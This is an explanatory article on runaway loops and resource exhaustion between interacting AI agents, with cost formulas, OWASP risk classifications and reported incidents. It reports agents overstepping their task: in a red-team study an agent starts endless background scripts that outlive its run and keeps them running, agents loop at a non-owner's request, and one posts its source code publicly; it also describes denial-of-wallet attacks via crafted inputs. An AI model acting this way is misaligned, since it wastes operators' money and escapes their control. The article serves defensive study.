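# Resource exhaustion and runaway loops between interacting AI agents

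## What resource exhaustion between AI agents means

Resource exhaustion between AI agents is a failure in which programs built on language models keep creating work for one another, through messages, calls or delegated tasks, until they use up money, computing capacity or some other limited resource. It can happen by accident, as when two agents keep answering each other because neither has a rule for stopping. An attacker can also cause it deliberately by feeding an agent text or tool results that make the work grow. Either way, the operator pays for every step, usually to a company that sells access to the model.

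Older software has similar faults, such as accidental infinite loops and out-of-office email responders that keep replying to each other. In a loop of language-model calls, however, each pass costs a noticeable amount of money. Nobody can tell from the code whether there will be another pass, either, because a model's output determines that while the program runs.

### How an agent spends money

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, normally more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

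An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, and that decides its own next step. A tool is a function the program makes available to the model, such as a web search, a database lookup or a way to send email. To make a tool call, the model writes out the tool's name and inputs, and the program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software risks, defines an agent more broadly as software that perceives its environment, reasons about it and acts on its own to reach set objectives. That definition would include many systems with no language model. The narrower one is more useful for questions of cost, because repeated model calls increase the bill.

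A turn is one model call and the tool calls it leads to. A run is everything that one request triggers, including the work of all the agents called along the way. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent where a parcel is. On the first turn, the model requests the order record. On the second, it reads the record and requests the carrier's tracking data. On the third, it writes the answer. This run has three turns and two tool calls.

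The model keeps nothing between calls, so to continue a conversation it has to reread the instructions, the question, and every earlier reply and tool result. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second and 10,000 on the tenth, for a total of 55,000. Over twenty calls it reads 210,000, nearly four times as many tokens for twice the turns. Many providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which slows the growth in cost but doesn't stop it. The cost per call levels off only when the conversation reaches the model's input limit, or when the program starts to cut or summarise old material.

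### Three ways agents interact, and how each can form a cycle

In a conversation, agents exchange messages and all of them stay active. For example, a buyer's agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote, the supplier's agent asks about delivery dates, and after a few messages they agree. The buyer's agent then sends its thanks, the supplier's agent acknowledges the thanks, and the buyer's agent confirms the acknowledgement. Each message prompts the next, and the exchange ends only if one side has a way to stay silent. Agents can also be in a conversation without addressing each other directly. If one agent comments on support tickets and another reacts to every new comment, they are in a conversation, even if their developers don't know about each other.

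In a handoff, one agent passes control of the task to another and stops. For example, a phone company might have one agent for billing and another for technical support. A customer complains about a charge for a router that never worked. The billing agent decides that the faulty router is the real issue and hands the customer to the technical support agent, which sees a disputed charge and hands the customer back. Both agents follow their instructions sensibly, but they keep passing the customer back and forth. Only one agent is active at a time, but the transcript usually travels with the task and grows with every handoff.

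Delegation means that one agent gives another a subtask and waits for the result. For example, a report-writing agent asks a fact-checking agent to confirm a figure. The fact-checker cannot find a source, so it calls the report-writer to ask where the figure came from. That call starts a new copy of the report-writer, which sees an unconfirmed figure and calls the fact-checker again. No call returns, and the chain of waiting agents keeps growing.

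An agent can also delegate several subtasks at once. The number it delegates in one step is that step's fan-out, which strongly affects how fast a cycle grows. With a fan-out of one, the report-writer and fact-checker add one agent per level. If each of them started two subtasks, 1,024 agents would be at work ten levels down.

Real systems mix these patterns, and the easiest way to look for cycles is to draw the system, with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent can message, hand off to or call another. If a path of arrows leads back to its starting point, a cycle is possible. An agent that repeatedly retries a failing tool is also a cycle, with a single point. The diagram shows only the connections its designer knows about, so the cycle between the two agents on the ticket queue would not appear in either developer's diagram.

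Developers often build cycles between agents on purpose, commonly by having a writing agent and a reviewing agent pass drafts back and forth until the reviewer approves. A cycle becomes a runaway loop when no effective limit stops it. A limit is effective only if it covers the whole cycle and nothing the model writes can extend it. Telling the model to stop after three revisions is not an effective limit, because the model may miscount or text in the draft may persuade it to continue. A ten-turn cap on the reviewer does not limit the whole cycle if the count resets each time the writer calls the reviewer.

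### The bill, lost capacity and repeated actions

The most obvious harm is the bill, which can grow out of proportion to the request. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, as saying that a single user request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". He says the request may set off extended reasoning, repeated model calls, queries to outside services, code execution or new cloud workloads, and a failed step may lead to repeated retries. He adds that the outcome is the same whether an attacker caused the problem or an agent got caught in a loop.

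Cohen's list of consequences also includes drained quotas and worse service for other people, which are separate harms from the bill. Model providers limit how many requests and tokens an account may use per minute. If a company runs its customer chat and an overnight research agent on the same account, a loop in the research agent can use up the allowance and cause the customer chat to fail. A company that runs a model on its own machines gets no per-token bill but can still lose service this way.

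Each pass through a loop may repeat a tool's side effects, such as sending an email, placing an order, opening a ticket or issuing a refund. These actions can do serious damage at almost no computing cost. If a turn costs two cents, a run with a five-dollar budget can send 250 emails to the same customer before the money runs out, and the operator's spending reports will show nothing unusual. A spending cap therefore does not protect against duplicate actions. Preventing them requires a limit on the action itself, or a tool that detects repeated requests and carries them out only once.

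### Denial of service and denial of wallet

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users, traditionally by sending more traffic than it can handle. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's bill for usage-priced services, whether or not those services go down.

The term comes from serverless computing, a form of cloud computing in which a provider runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each execution. When a flood of requests would overwhelm a fixed server, a serverless platform adds capacity, so the site stays up and the owner pays for every execution.

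Language models are also billed by use, and OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes denial of wallet much as it is described for cloud services, with an attacker starting a high volume of operations to exploit pay-per-use pricing. Prompt Security, a vendor of AI security products, points out that with agents the attack may grow inside the workflow, without a visible flood of traffic. With one ordinary request, an attacker might push an agent to repeat a task that never meets its stopping condition, retry a failing tool without end, delegate the same work to several agents, or keep retrieving new data.

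A useful measure of such attacks is the amplification factor, which is the resources a task consumes under attack divided by the resources it normally consumes. If a question normally costs two cents to answer and a manipulated document raises that to a dollar, the factor is 50. Because the factor is a ratio, a large factor on a cheap task may matter less to the operator than a small factor on an expensive one. An accidental loop can cost as much as an attack, but the term "denial of wallet" properly refers to the attack.

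### How OWASP classifies the problem

Research on this subject is new. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) calls it an emerging area that needs a clearer overview. Practitioners usually refer to OWASP, whose ranked lists many companies use as checklists.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications has an entry called unbounded consumption, which was No. 10 in the 2025 list. OWASP defined it there as an application allowing "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (uses of a model to produce output), which can result in denial of service, financial loss, model theft and degraded service. The entry covers floods of input, very demanding queries, denial of wallet, and attackers who query a model at length to copy it. Every example starts with an outsider sending the application too much input, input that is too demanding, or input crafted to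 extract the model's secrets. None involves agents that trigger each other after one normal request. Of the fifteen countermeasures, the closest to a loop limit is a restriction on the number of queued actions and total actions.

OWASP (2026) released the next edition at the start of August 2026, and unbounded consumption moved up to No. 6, the largest rise on the list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from a security-testing company, the emphasis shifted from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where attackers trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer, and chains of connected tools both raise the cost of a single request. OWASP therefore no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient. It also asks for cost controls that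 count tokens, spending caps, and agent-level circuit breakers, which are controls outside the agents that halt further calls when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a penetration-testing firm, is more specific about the risk for interacting agents. It notes that one request can fan out into many operations and recommends that the circuit breakers limit recursion depth and loops.

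Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists request quotas among the measures OWASP still advises for this entry. Quotas defend well against a flood of requests, but they do not stop a single request from multiplying once it has been accepted.

The new rank doesn't show how often agents run out of control. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its community vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Invicti explains that the vote carried three-quarters of the weight, so the four-place rise mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. Accidental loops that end in a large bill are also unlikely to appear in vulnerability databases.

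OWASP also has separate guidance for agents, and its first report on agentic threats lists Resource Overload as threat T4. *Agent Security*, a newsletter review of agent threats by securedgenai, describes this as targeting computation, memory and service capacity to slow a system or make it fail. One example it gives is prompts that trigger infinite loops. This is again an attack, but it affects the agent's own processing.

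OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and the 2026 entry on unbounded consumption refers readers to it. The eighth item on the list, ASI08, is cascading failures. Fainstein's developer post, *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, quotes a definition in which a single fault "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". The fault may be a hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) or a malicious input, so the definition covers accidents as well as attacks. Fainstein also names feedback loops, in which two agents' outputs become each other's inputs, as one way such failures spread. SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that OWASP's list of symptoms includes feedback, rapid propagation and spread from one customer's systems to another's.

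Still, a runaway loop need not spread the way a cascade does. The buyer's and supplier's agents that thank each other until morning corrupt no data and bring down no other system, so their loop fits better under unbounded consumption, even though no attacker is involved. The report-writer and fact-checker could reasonably go under either heading, because their calls take capacity from everything else on the account.

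## Working out what a run can cost at worst

Before choosing a limit, an operator needs to know what a run could cost without one, or with the limits already in place. In a post about TokenOps, a cost-control system it built, Microsoft calculates the cost of a run as the sum, over all its model calls, of the input tokens times the input price plus the output tokens times the output price. The worst case therefore depends on how many calls can happen and how many tokens each call can involve. The tokens per call keep rising as a conversation gets longer, and delegation increases the number of calls.

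### A conversation that keeps growing

Let P be the fixed text that a model reads on every call, such as its instructions and the descriptions of its tools, and let g be the number of tokens each message adds to the conversation. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + g, and call number n reads P + g(n − 1). Adding up n calls gives n lots of P, plus g times the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1). That sum equals n(n − 1)/2, so:

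input tokens over n messages = nP + g·n(n − 1)/2

With P and g both at 1,000, ten calls use 55,000 tokens, as in the earlier example. The first term grows in proportion to the number of messages, and the second grows with its square. The second term is larger once n exceeds 2P/g + 1.

Stevens Institute of Technology estimates that an agent which criticises and retries its own work for ten cycles can use 50 times the tokens of a single pass. The formula gives a similar figure for the institute's example, in which each turn adds 100 tokens of input and 100 of output. Over ten turns the agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and the total of 11,000 is 55 times the 200 tokens used in the first turn.

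Suppose two agents keep answering each other, and each rereads the whole conversation before every reply. Each has 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, each message is 500 tokens long, and the model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Over 200 messages, the agents read 10.95 million tokens for $43.80 and write 100,000 for $2, a total of about $46. Over 1,000 messages, they read 254.75 million tokens and the total is about $1,029. Five times as many messages cost about 22 times as much, and nearly all of the money pays for rereading.

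These prices are realistic. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for long-running agent work, at $4 and $20. Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice as much and Claude Sonnet 5.5 half as much. The 5,000 tokens of fixed text are a modest figure, since Anthropic's set of browser tools alone adds about 6,600 tokens to a request.

A cheaper model lowers the bill but can make it grow more steeply. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, and its output price also rises fivefold. The two agents' prompts would pass 100,000 tokens at message 192. On Haiku, 200 messages would cost about $1.50 and 1,000 would cost about $124, or roughly 80 times as much.

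The model's input limit does little to limit the cost of a run. Opus 5.5 charges the same price per token up to its limit of a million tokens, and the example conversation would not reach that limit until about message 1,990, after costing about $4,000. If the program then dropped old messages to stay just under the limit, each further message would cost about $4.

#### Choosing values for the worst case

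The example assumes messages have a steady length, but a tool result can be far longer than a message. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. At $4 per million tokens, one such paper costs $0.50 to read and another $0.50 on every later turn while it stays in the agent's history. For a worst case, g should therefore be the largest result a tool can return, which is known only if something caps it. Anthropic's page-fetching tool has a setting for this cap.

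The safe figure for output is the maximum the program allows per call, because providers normally charge for a reasoning model's intermediate working as output, even if it never appears in the conversation. Microsoft cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question, with no gain in accuracy. If the maximum is 8,000 tokens, the output of 1,000 messages could cost $160, compared with the $10 allowed in the example.

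In a similar illustration from OWASP's 2026 list, quoted by SC Media, a turn costs roughly $0.001 at first and about $0.50 by turn 100, as the agent rereads a growing history. OWASP notes that no single request triggers a rate limit, yet many concurrent or long-lived sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. At $4 per million tokens, the formula reproduces these per-turn costs if the history grows from 250 tokens to 125,000, or by about 1,260 tokens per turn, half an average web page. The hundred turns would cost about $25 in total, so ten such sessions would cost about $250. A single session of 300 turns would cost nearly as much.

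The 500-fold rise depends on an almost empty first prompt, though. Its 250 tokens are fewer than the 286 that Anthropic adds to a request on Opus 5.5 to enable tools. In the two-agent conversation, which starts with a fuller prompt, the cost per message rises less than eightfold over the first hundred messages, from $0.03 to about $0.23. The total cost of a run is a better guide to the damage than the ratio between its first and last turns.

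### What caching and compaction change

Prompt caching discounts recently processed text when the next call begins with the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary price. The two agents have different instructions, so each needs its own cache. On each call, an agent reads its earlier history at the discounted price and stores the two newest messages at the higher price.

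| Messages | Input tokens | No caching | Cache always valid | Cache always expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 195,000 | $0.98 | $0.38 | $1.18 |
| 200 | 10,950,000 | $45.80 | $5.19 | $56.75 |
| 1,000 | 254,750,000 | $1,029 | $66 | $1,284 |

Caching cuts the bill for 1,000 messages by a factor of nearly 16. The cost still grows faster than the conversation, since five times as many messages cost almost 13 times as much. The last column gives the cost if more than five minutes always pass between one agent's calls. Each call then stores the whole history again at the higher price, and the run costs more than it would without caching. Two agents that react to each other's comments on a ticket every ten minutes would be in this position. Anthropic's one-hour storage, at twice the input price, would suit them better. However, a developer has to switch caching on, and a small change near the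 start of the prompt can stop it from working, so a worst-case figure should not assume the discount.

Even at the discount, rereading is a large part of what agents cost. Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 and estimated that this would make most agentic work on the model about 20% cheaper (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). That implies cache reads had made up about 40% of the cost of that work.

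With compaction, the program replaces old messages with a summary whenever the history reaches a set length. If it does so at 50,000 tokens, no call in the example reads more than 55,000. A thousand messages then use at most 55 million input tokens and cost at most $230, including output. The real figure would be nearer half that, because the history starts short again after each summary. The summaries add a few dollars, and each one requires the program to store a new cache.

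When every call is capped this way, the total grows only in proportion to the number of messages. Two agents that never stop will still spend without limit, but at a steady rate.

### Delegation trees

Microsoft calculates the number of calls in a run by multiplying the length of the loop by the number of subagents working in parallel. That is enough when one agent coordinates a single layer of subagents. If the subagents can start subagents of their own, the number of calls multiplies again at every level.

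Suppose every agent delegates once, with a fan-out of b, and the chain may go d levels below the first agent. There is one agent at the top, then b, then b², and so on down to b to the power d. Call the total S. Multiplying S by b shifts every term down one level, so bS − S leaves only the difference between the new last term and the first. That gives:

agents in the tree = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

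With a fan-out of one and a depth limit of d, the total is d + 1 agents. A fan-out of five and a depth of three allow 156 agents. Raising the fan-out to six allows 259, while raising the depth to four instead allows 781. If an operator can tighten only one limit, tightening the depth limit usually reduces the total more.

A turn limit on each agent looks like protection, but the limits multiply. Take three levels of agents, each agent with a limit of 10 turns, and let each turn above the bottom level call one subagent. The top agent makes 10 model calls and starts 10 subagents. Those make 100 calls and start 100 more, which make 1,000. The run can therefore make 1,110 model calls, although no agent in it exceeds ten. If agents always keep their last turn for writing an answer, the total falls to 910, but only the limit itself is guaranteed. With T turns per agent and a fan-out of b on every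 turn, the general form is:

model calls = T × (1 + bT + (bT)² + … + (bT)^d)

Two subagents per turn would raise the total from 1,110 to 4,210, and a fourth level with one subagent per turn would raise it to 11,110. Frameworks define a turn differently, so T has to come from the documentation of the framework in use.

The cost of the tree depends on how much each subagent reads. If every agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 500, ten turns cost about $0.39, and the whole tree of 111 agents costs about $43. A single conversation of 1,110 messages would cost about $1,264. The tree costs less because each subagent begins with a short history. If the program gave each of the 100 agents at the bottom a copy of a 50,000-token transcript, they would read 50 million extra tokens over their ten turns, which would add $200 to the bill.

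A tree of subagents can also grow much faster than a loop between two agents. At ten seconds a message, two agents need almost three hours to exchange 1,000 messages. If every agent starts ten subagents at once, a single agent grows into a tree of 1,111 agents in three rounds of delegation, perhaps within a minute.

The sum should also include non-token charges. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search on each of the 1,110 turns would add $11.10 to a $43 run.

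### Retries in several layers

Retries multiply in the same way. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, gives the example of a database that is too overloaded to answer. The backend, frontend and browser code each retry three times, making four attempts per layer, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. In general, r attempts at each of L layers can cause up to r^L attempts on the database. For this reason, Google advises against retrying at more than one layer.

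Agent systems can easily end up with several layers of retries. The library that contacts a service may retry, the framework may retry the tool that uses the library, and the model may call the tool again after receiving the error. Without a turn limit, there is no fixed cap on the model's attempts. Each error returned to the model also stays in its history and adds to the input of later calls. If each of the 1,110 calls in the delegation tree had three retry layers, each allowing four attempts, there could be up to 71,040 attempts.

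Not all of those retries would cost money. Anthropic, for example, does not bill a web search that fails with an error. Retries are expensive when the model did the work but the program discarded it, perhaps because the answer arrived after a time limit or in the wrong format.

### Measured use of tokens

Ordinary runs stay far below these ceilings, but multi-agent systems do use more tokens than single agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. These figures imply that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the tasks behind them were not necessarily the same. Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (2026) reports a more direct comparison from Anthropic's later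 guidance, in which multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from copying context to several agents, coordination messages, and summaries written for handoffs.

Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic then added effort rules to the prompts, such as one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. Rules like these lower the typical cost but not the worst case, because the model can fail to follow them.

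Some of the overhead is waste. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) cites measurements of five-agent code-review systems in production, which used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per request. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens were context that the receiving agents did not act on. When every agent reads every message, the conversation formula applies to the whole group, with n as the total number of messages. Ten agents speaking ten times each would cost more than three times as much as five agents speaking ten times each.

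A loop's bill differs from the bills in multi-agent benchmarks in make-up as well as size. When output tokens are priced at five times input tokens, input makes up most of the bill only if there are more than five input tokens for every output token. The two agents in the worked example start at ten to one and average about 510 to one over 1,000 messages. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that found only two to three input tokens per output token in multi-agent systems. The survey concludes that loading context is the dominant cost, which is true of the token count, but at these prices output would make up most of the bill.

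Runs with more agents don't always use more tokens. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a paper on an industrial maintenance benchmark, single-agent runs averaged 121,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs. The single-agent group included the type of task that used the most tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the overhead of adding agents. It does show that an operator can't estimate cost from the number of agents alone.

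The extra spending is not always wasteful. Anthropic's multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, and on a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic says multiple agents help mainly by using enough tokens on the problem. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for how many tokens each call has left for reasoning when the total is fixed. It subtracts the tokens taken up by instructions and message histories, then divides the rest by the number of agents times the number of rounds. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, four rounds, and five agents that each need 4,000 tokens of such overhead, each call has 4,000 tokens left for reasoning. A single agent answering once would have 96,000. Tran and Kiela (2026), cited in the paper, found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent debate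 when both had the same number of thinking tokens. A tight cap may therefore hurt a multi-agent system more than a single agent.

Average token use is a poor guide to any one run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task. The coding problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, a difference that would cost $28 as uncached input at $4 per million. Token use also varied most between runs on the problems that used the most tokens. Input tokens grow quadratically when an agent rereads its own history, as derived above, although the paper calls the growth exponential.

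*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that two runs of the same prompt can differ by a factor of 30. Its own reruns of coding tasks showed a spread of only 1.34, and rewording the task did not change it. A developer who runs a handful of tests will see a spread closer to the second figure. A limit based on those tests alone may be too low for legitimate hard tasks, and the tests don't show what a loop would cost.

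Asking the model for an estimate doesn't help much either. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, leading models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low.

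## Why agents keep each other running, and recorded cases

The calculations above take the number of messages or calls as given. That number depends on what causes each new turn, and often no single part of the system is faulty when a run goes on too long. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops*, a reference page from a company that sells limits on agents' tool calls, describes pairs of agents that follow their instructions precisely and never finish. It also notes that the model choosing the next call can't see what the call will cost, which is true for every cause below.

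### No agreed end to a conversation

The simplest case is the buyer's and supplier's agents that keep thanking each other. Each program calls its model whenever a message arrives and sends back whatever the model writes, so even an announcement that the conversation is over triggers another reply.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) recorded this behaviour in agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to memory, tools, scheduled jobs and messaging services. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make the agents fail. During an argument on the chat service Discord, an agent named Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who addressed it. The team concluded that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed there, because Ash had no way to ignore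 a message. People sent these messages, but messages from another agent would have had the same effect.

OpenClaw does let agents stay silent elsewhere. Every 30 minutes, by default, it prompts each agent to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code, which the framework discards. A similar code for conversations would let either agent end an exchange. It would not reliably limit exchanges, though, because the model would still decide when to use it.

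### A reviewer that always asks for more

A writing agent submits a draft, and a reviewing agent objects to parts of it. The writer responds by adding material, and the reviewer then objects to the additions. okodi sketches such an exchange between an analysis agent and a verification agent in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*. The verifier asks for data sources and a fuller methodology section, then finds that the new text has the wrong format and needs further checks.

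A writing agent and a reviewing agent can keep each other running when the reviewer is told to look for problems but has no fixed standard for acceptance. A long document nearly always has something to criticise, and each round of corrections makes it longer. A reviewer that doesn't see its own earlier comments may also reverse them, asking for more detail in one round and for cuts in the next. The agents then alternate between two drafts. If the reviewer could only tick off items on a list written in the first round, the remaining work would shrink each time.

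A single agent can get into the same position without a reviewer. PolicyLayer describes an agent whose goal is so loosely worded that no tool result ever counts as meeting it. An instruction to research a market thoroughly is one example, because another search can always turn up something new.

### Two agents that each need the other

Agent A asks agent B for help. B can't tell what A wants and asks for clarification. A doesn't have the missing detail, so it rephrases its request, and B asks again. The detail is probably with the user or in a database that neither agent can read, but neither has instructions to look beyond the other. The report-writer and the fact-checker get stuck in the same way, but they delegate, so each question also starts another copy of an agent.

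A related fault is a deadlock, in which each agent waits for the other to finish its part. A diagram would show the same cycle, but the agents exchange no messages, so a deadlock uses almost no resources until a timeout triggers retries or a scheduled job starts polling each agent for progress.

### Retrying an error that will not clear

An agent that gets an error from a tool may repeat the same call and get the same error. Retrying makes sense if the service was briefly overloaded, but it can't fix a revoked password or a missing file. Error messages often don't show whether a fault is temporary, and a model instructed to complete the task may treat every failure as if it were. PolicyLayer calls the result a retry storm and notes that it can run at full speed.

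Timeouts can cause the most expensive retries. Suppose a program waits 60 seconds for a service that needs 90 seconds to process a large document. The program gives up, but the service finishes the work and charges for it. The agent sees only a timeout, which looks temporary, so it asks again. The service charges full price for every attempt, but the agent never gets a result because the document always takes longer to process than the program waits.

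### Actions that trigger themselves

Some agents start work when something happens, such as the arrival of a new file or comment. If the work produces another event of the same kind, the agent starts itself again. An agent that summarises every new document in a folder and saves its summaries there will also summarise the summaries.

An agent can also repeat an action because the action doesn't remove the condition that triggered it. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. The old emails stayed in the inbox, and nobody had specified when an email counted as dealt with. The researchers first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

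Duplicate messages can cause the same problem. A developer who posts as nerudek ran several agents joined by a message bridge, a program that passes messages between them. The developer attributes 5,080 requests and about 400 million input tokens in 15 hours to one missing check for duplicates. That averages one request every 11 seconds, with about 79,000 input tokens each. At $4 per million tokens without caching, the input would have cost about $1,600. This is one developer's own account, and nerudek also says everything looked normal from the outside, as one would expect when every request succeeds.

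### Background jobs with no end

A user asks an agent to monitor something. The agent writes a script or schedules a recurring task, reports that the work is done, and stops. The script or task keeps running, so a turn limit or budget that applies only to the agent's original run does not stop it.

A script that only checks files uses some processor time and perhaps disk space, but a job that wakes an agent incurs a charge for a model call every time it runs. OpenClaw's half-hourly check-in makes 48 calls a day. If each call reads 20,000 tokens of instructions and history at $4 per million, one agent costs about $115 a month, even when it has nothing to report.

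### The looping experiment in *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues also tried to make agents loop on purpose, an idea that came from a false alarm. Two of their agents, Ash and Flux, had been replying to each other on Discord, and the researcher who ran them panicked and shut Flux down. The team later found that a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting the agents to write more. A count of messages between the agents would not have distinguished this conversation from a real loop.

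Flux was running again for the experiment, which had four attempts. All the requests came through Discord from a non-owner, the study's term for someone with no administrative authority over the agents. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In the first attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one modified file, checked at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, and declared the files stable, which met the request's condition for stopping.

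The second request had no such end. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor the same file for staleness, so each check would change the file. Ash wrote two shell scripts that looped forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, rather than looping itself. It started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. The non-owner then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly warned of wasted resources, conflicts over files, and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

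In the third attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages, which carried its user ID, for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out the problem and described it accurately but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

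In the last attempt, the non-owner told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question, so no reply could properly close the conversation. The exchange began with a question about how agents coordinate, and the agents turned it into a project of their own, designing a coordination protocol and writing it up as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

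The published accounts disagree about how long the relay lasted. According to the February 2026 preprint, it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and the owner intervened after more than a week. According to the later text on the *Agents of Chaos* website, the agents exchanged messages for about an hour on 8 February and then stopped their own relay jobs. The one-hour figure is better supported because it comes with a date and a definite ending, and the website links the account to logs of the Discord channel and of Ash's session. The preprint's figures also fit badly with a continuous conversation, since 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour.

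The correction changes who ended the loop as well as how long it ran. If the agents stopped without help, they left a loop that their instructions gave them no reason to leave. That is mildly encouraging, but it is one exchange on one model. OpenClaw's scheduler was also unreliable until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the relay, so the same instruction might produce a much longer loop on a system where scheduled jobs work.

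Either way, the relay probably cost little. At $20 per million tokens, even the preprint's 60,000 tokens would cost $1.20, though the total would be higher if that count covers only what the agents wrote and not what they reread. The scripts seem more worrying, because they came from a request for simple monitoring and had no stopping condition. A stranger in a chat channel was also able to start everything, so the case is relevant to deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

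Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and didn't estimate how often they occur. They cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges and spirals of token use across seven multi-agent frameworks, so the problem isn't limited to OpenClaw. They also cite work on loops inside a single model. Language models can fall into repetition that reinforces itself, and reasoning models can go in circles when they avoid a harder but correct action. An agent that rereads its own repetitive history on every turn may similarly be prone to repeating whole messages rather than phrases.

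### Two reported loops of a single agent

The best-documented accidental bill among these cases involved a single agent, with no conversation between agents. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes what happened to his own account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased his chats, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on his computer at home, and he wasn't checking it because he was in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection.

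In early July 2026, Albergotti noticed that OpenAI was charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The charges came to just under $500, or nearly a hundred top-ups, and OpenAI gave no refund. He had never limited how often Codex could buy more credit. A loop would normally stop when prepaid credit runs out, but automatic top-ups let it continue.

Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally". That may be right, but a model's account of an earlier failure is weak evidence of the cause. It seems most likely that the agent kept reviewing the same data because no result could satisfy its goal. The bill is easier to believe because a named journalist reported it from his own experience and had nothing to sell.

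A less well-supported case comes from a post on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, which nobody appears to have confirmed. The user reports that a research job displayed a failure message and showed no billable tokens, yet kept running on Google's servers for more than 92 hours. Despite a spending cap of €8, the user was billed for more than 26 million input tokens and ended up €138 overdue. If the report is accurate, the user had no reason to look for a loop, because the only status shown was that the job had failed.

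### The $47,000 story

Many articles about runaway agents cite the case of four agents that ran up a $47,000 bill while researching market data in late 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), an entry in a collection of case studies, traces the story to the company GetOnStack. okodi identifies Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who made it public. In ZenML's summary, agent A asked agent B for help, B asked A for clarification, and they continued for 11 days before anyone noticed.

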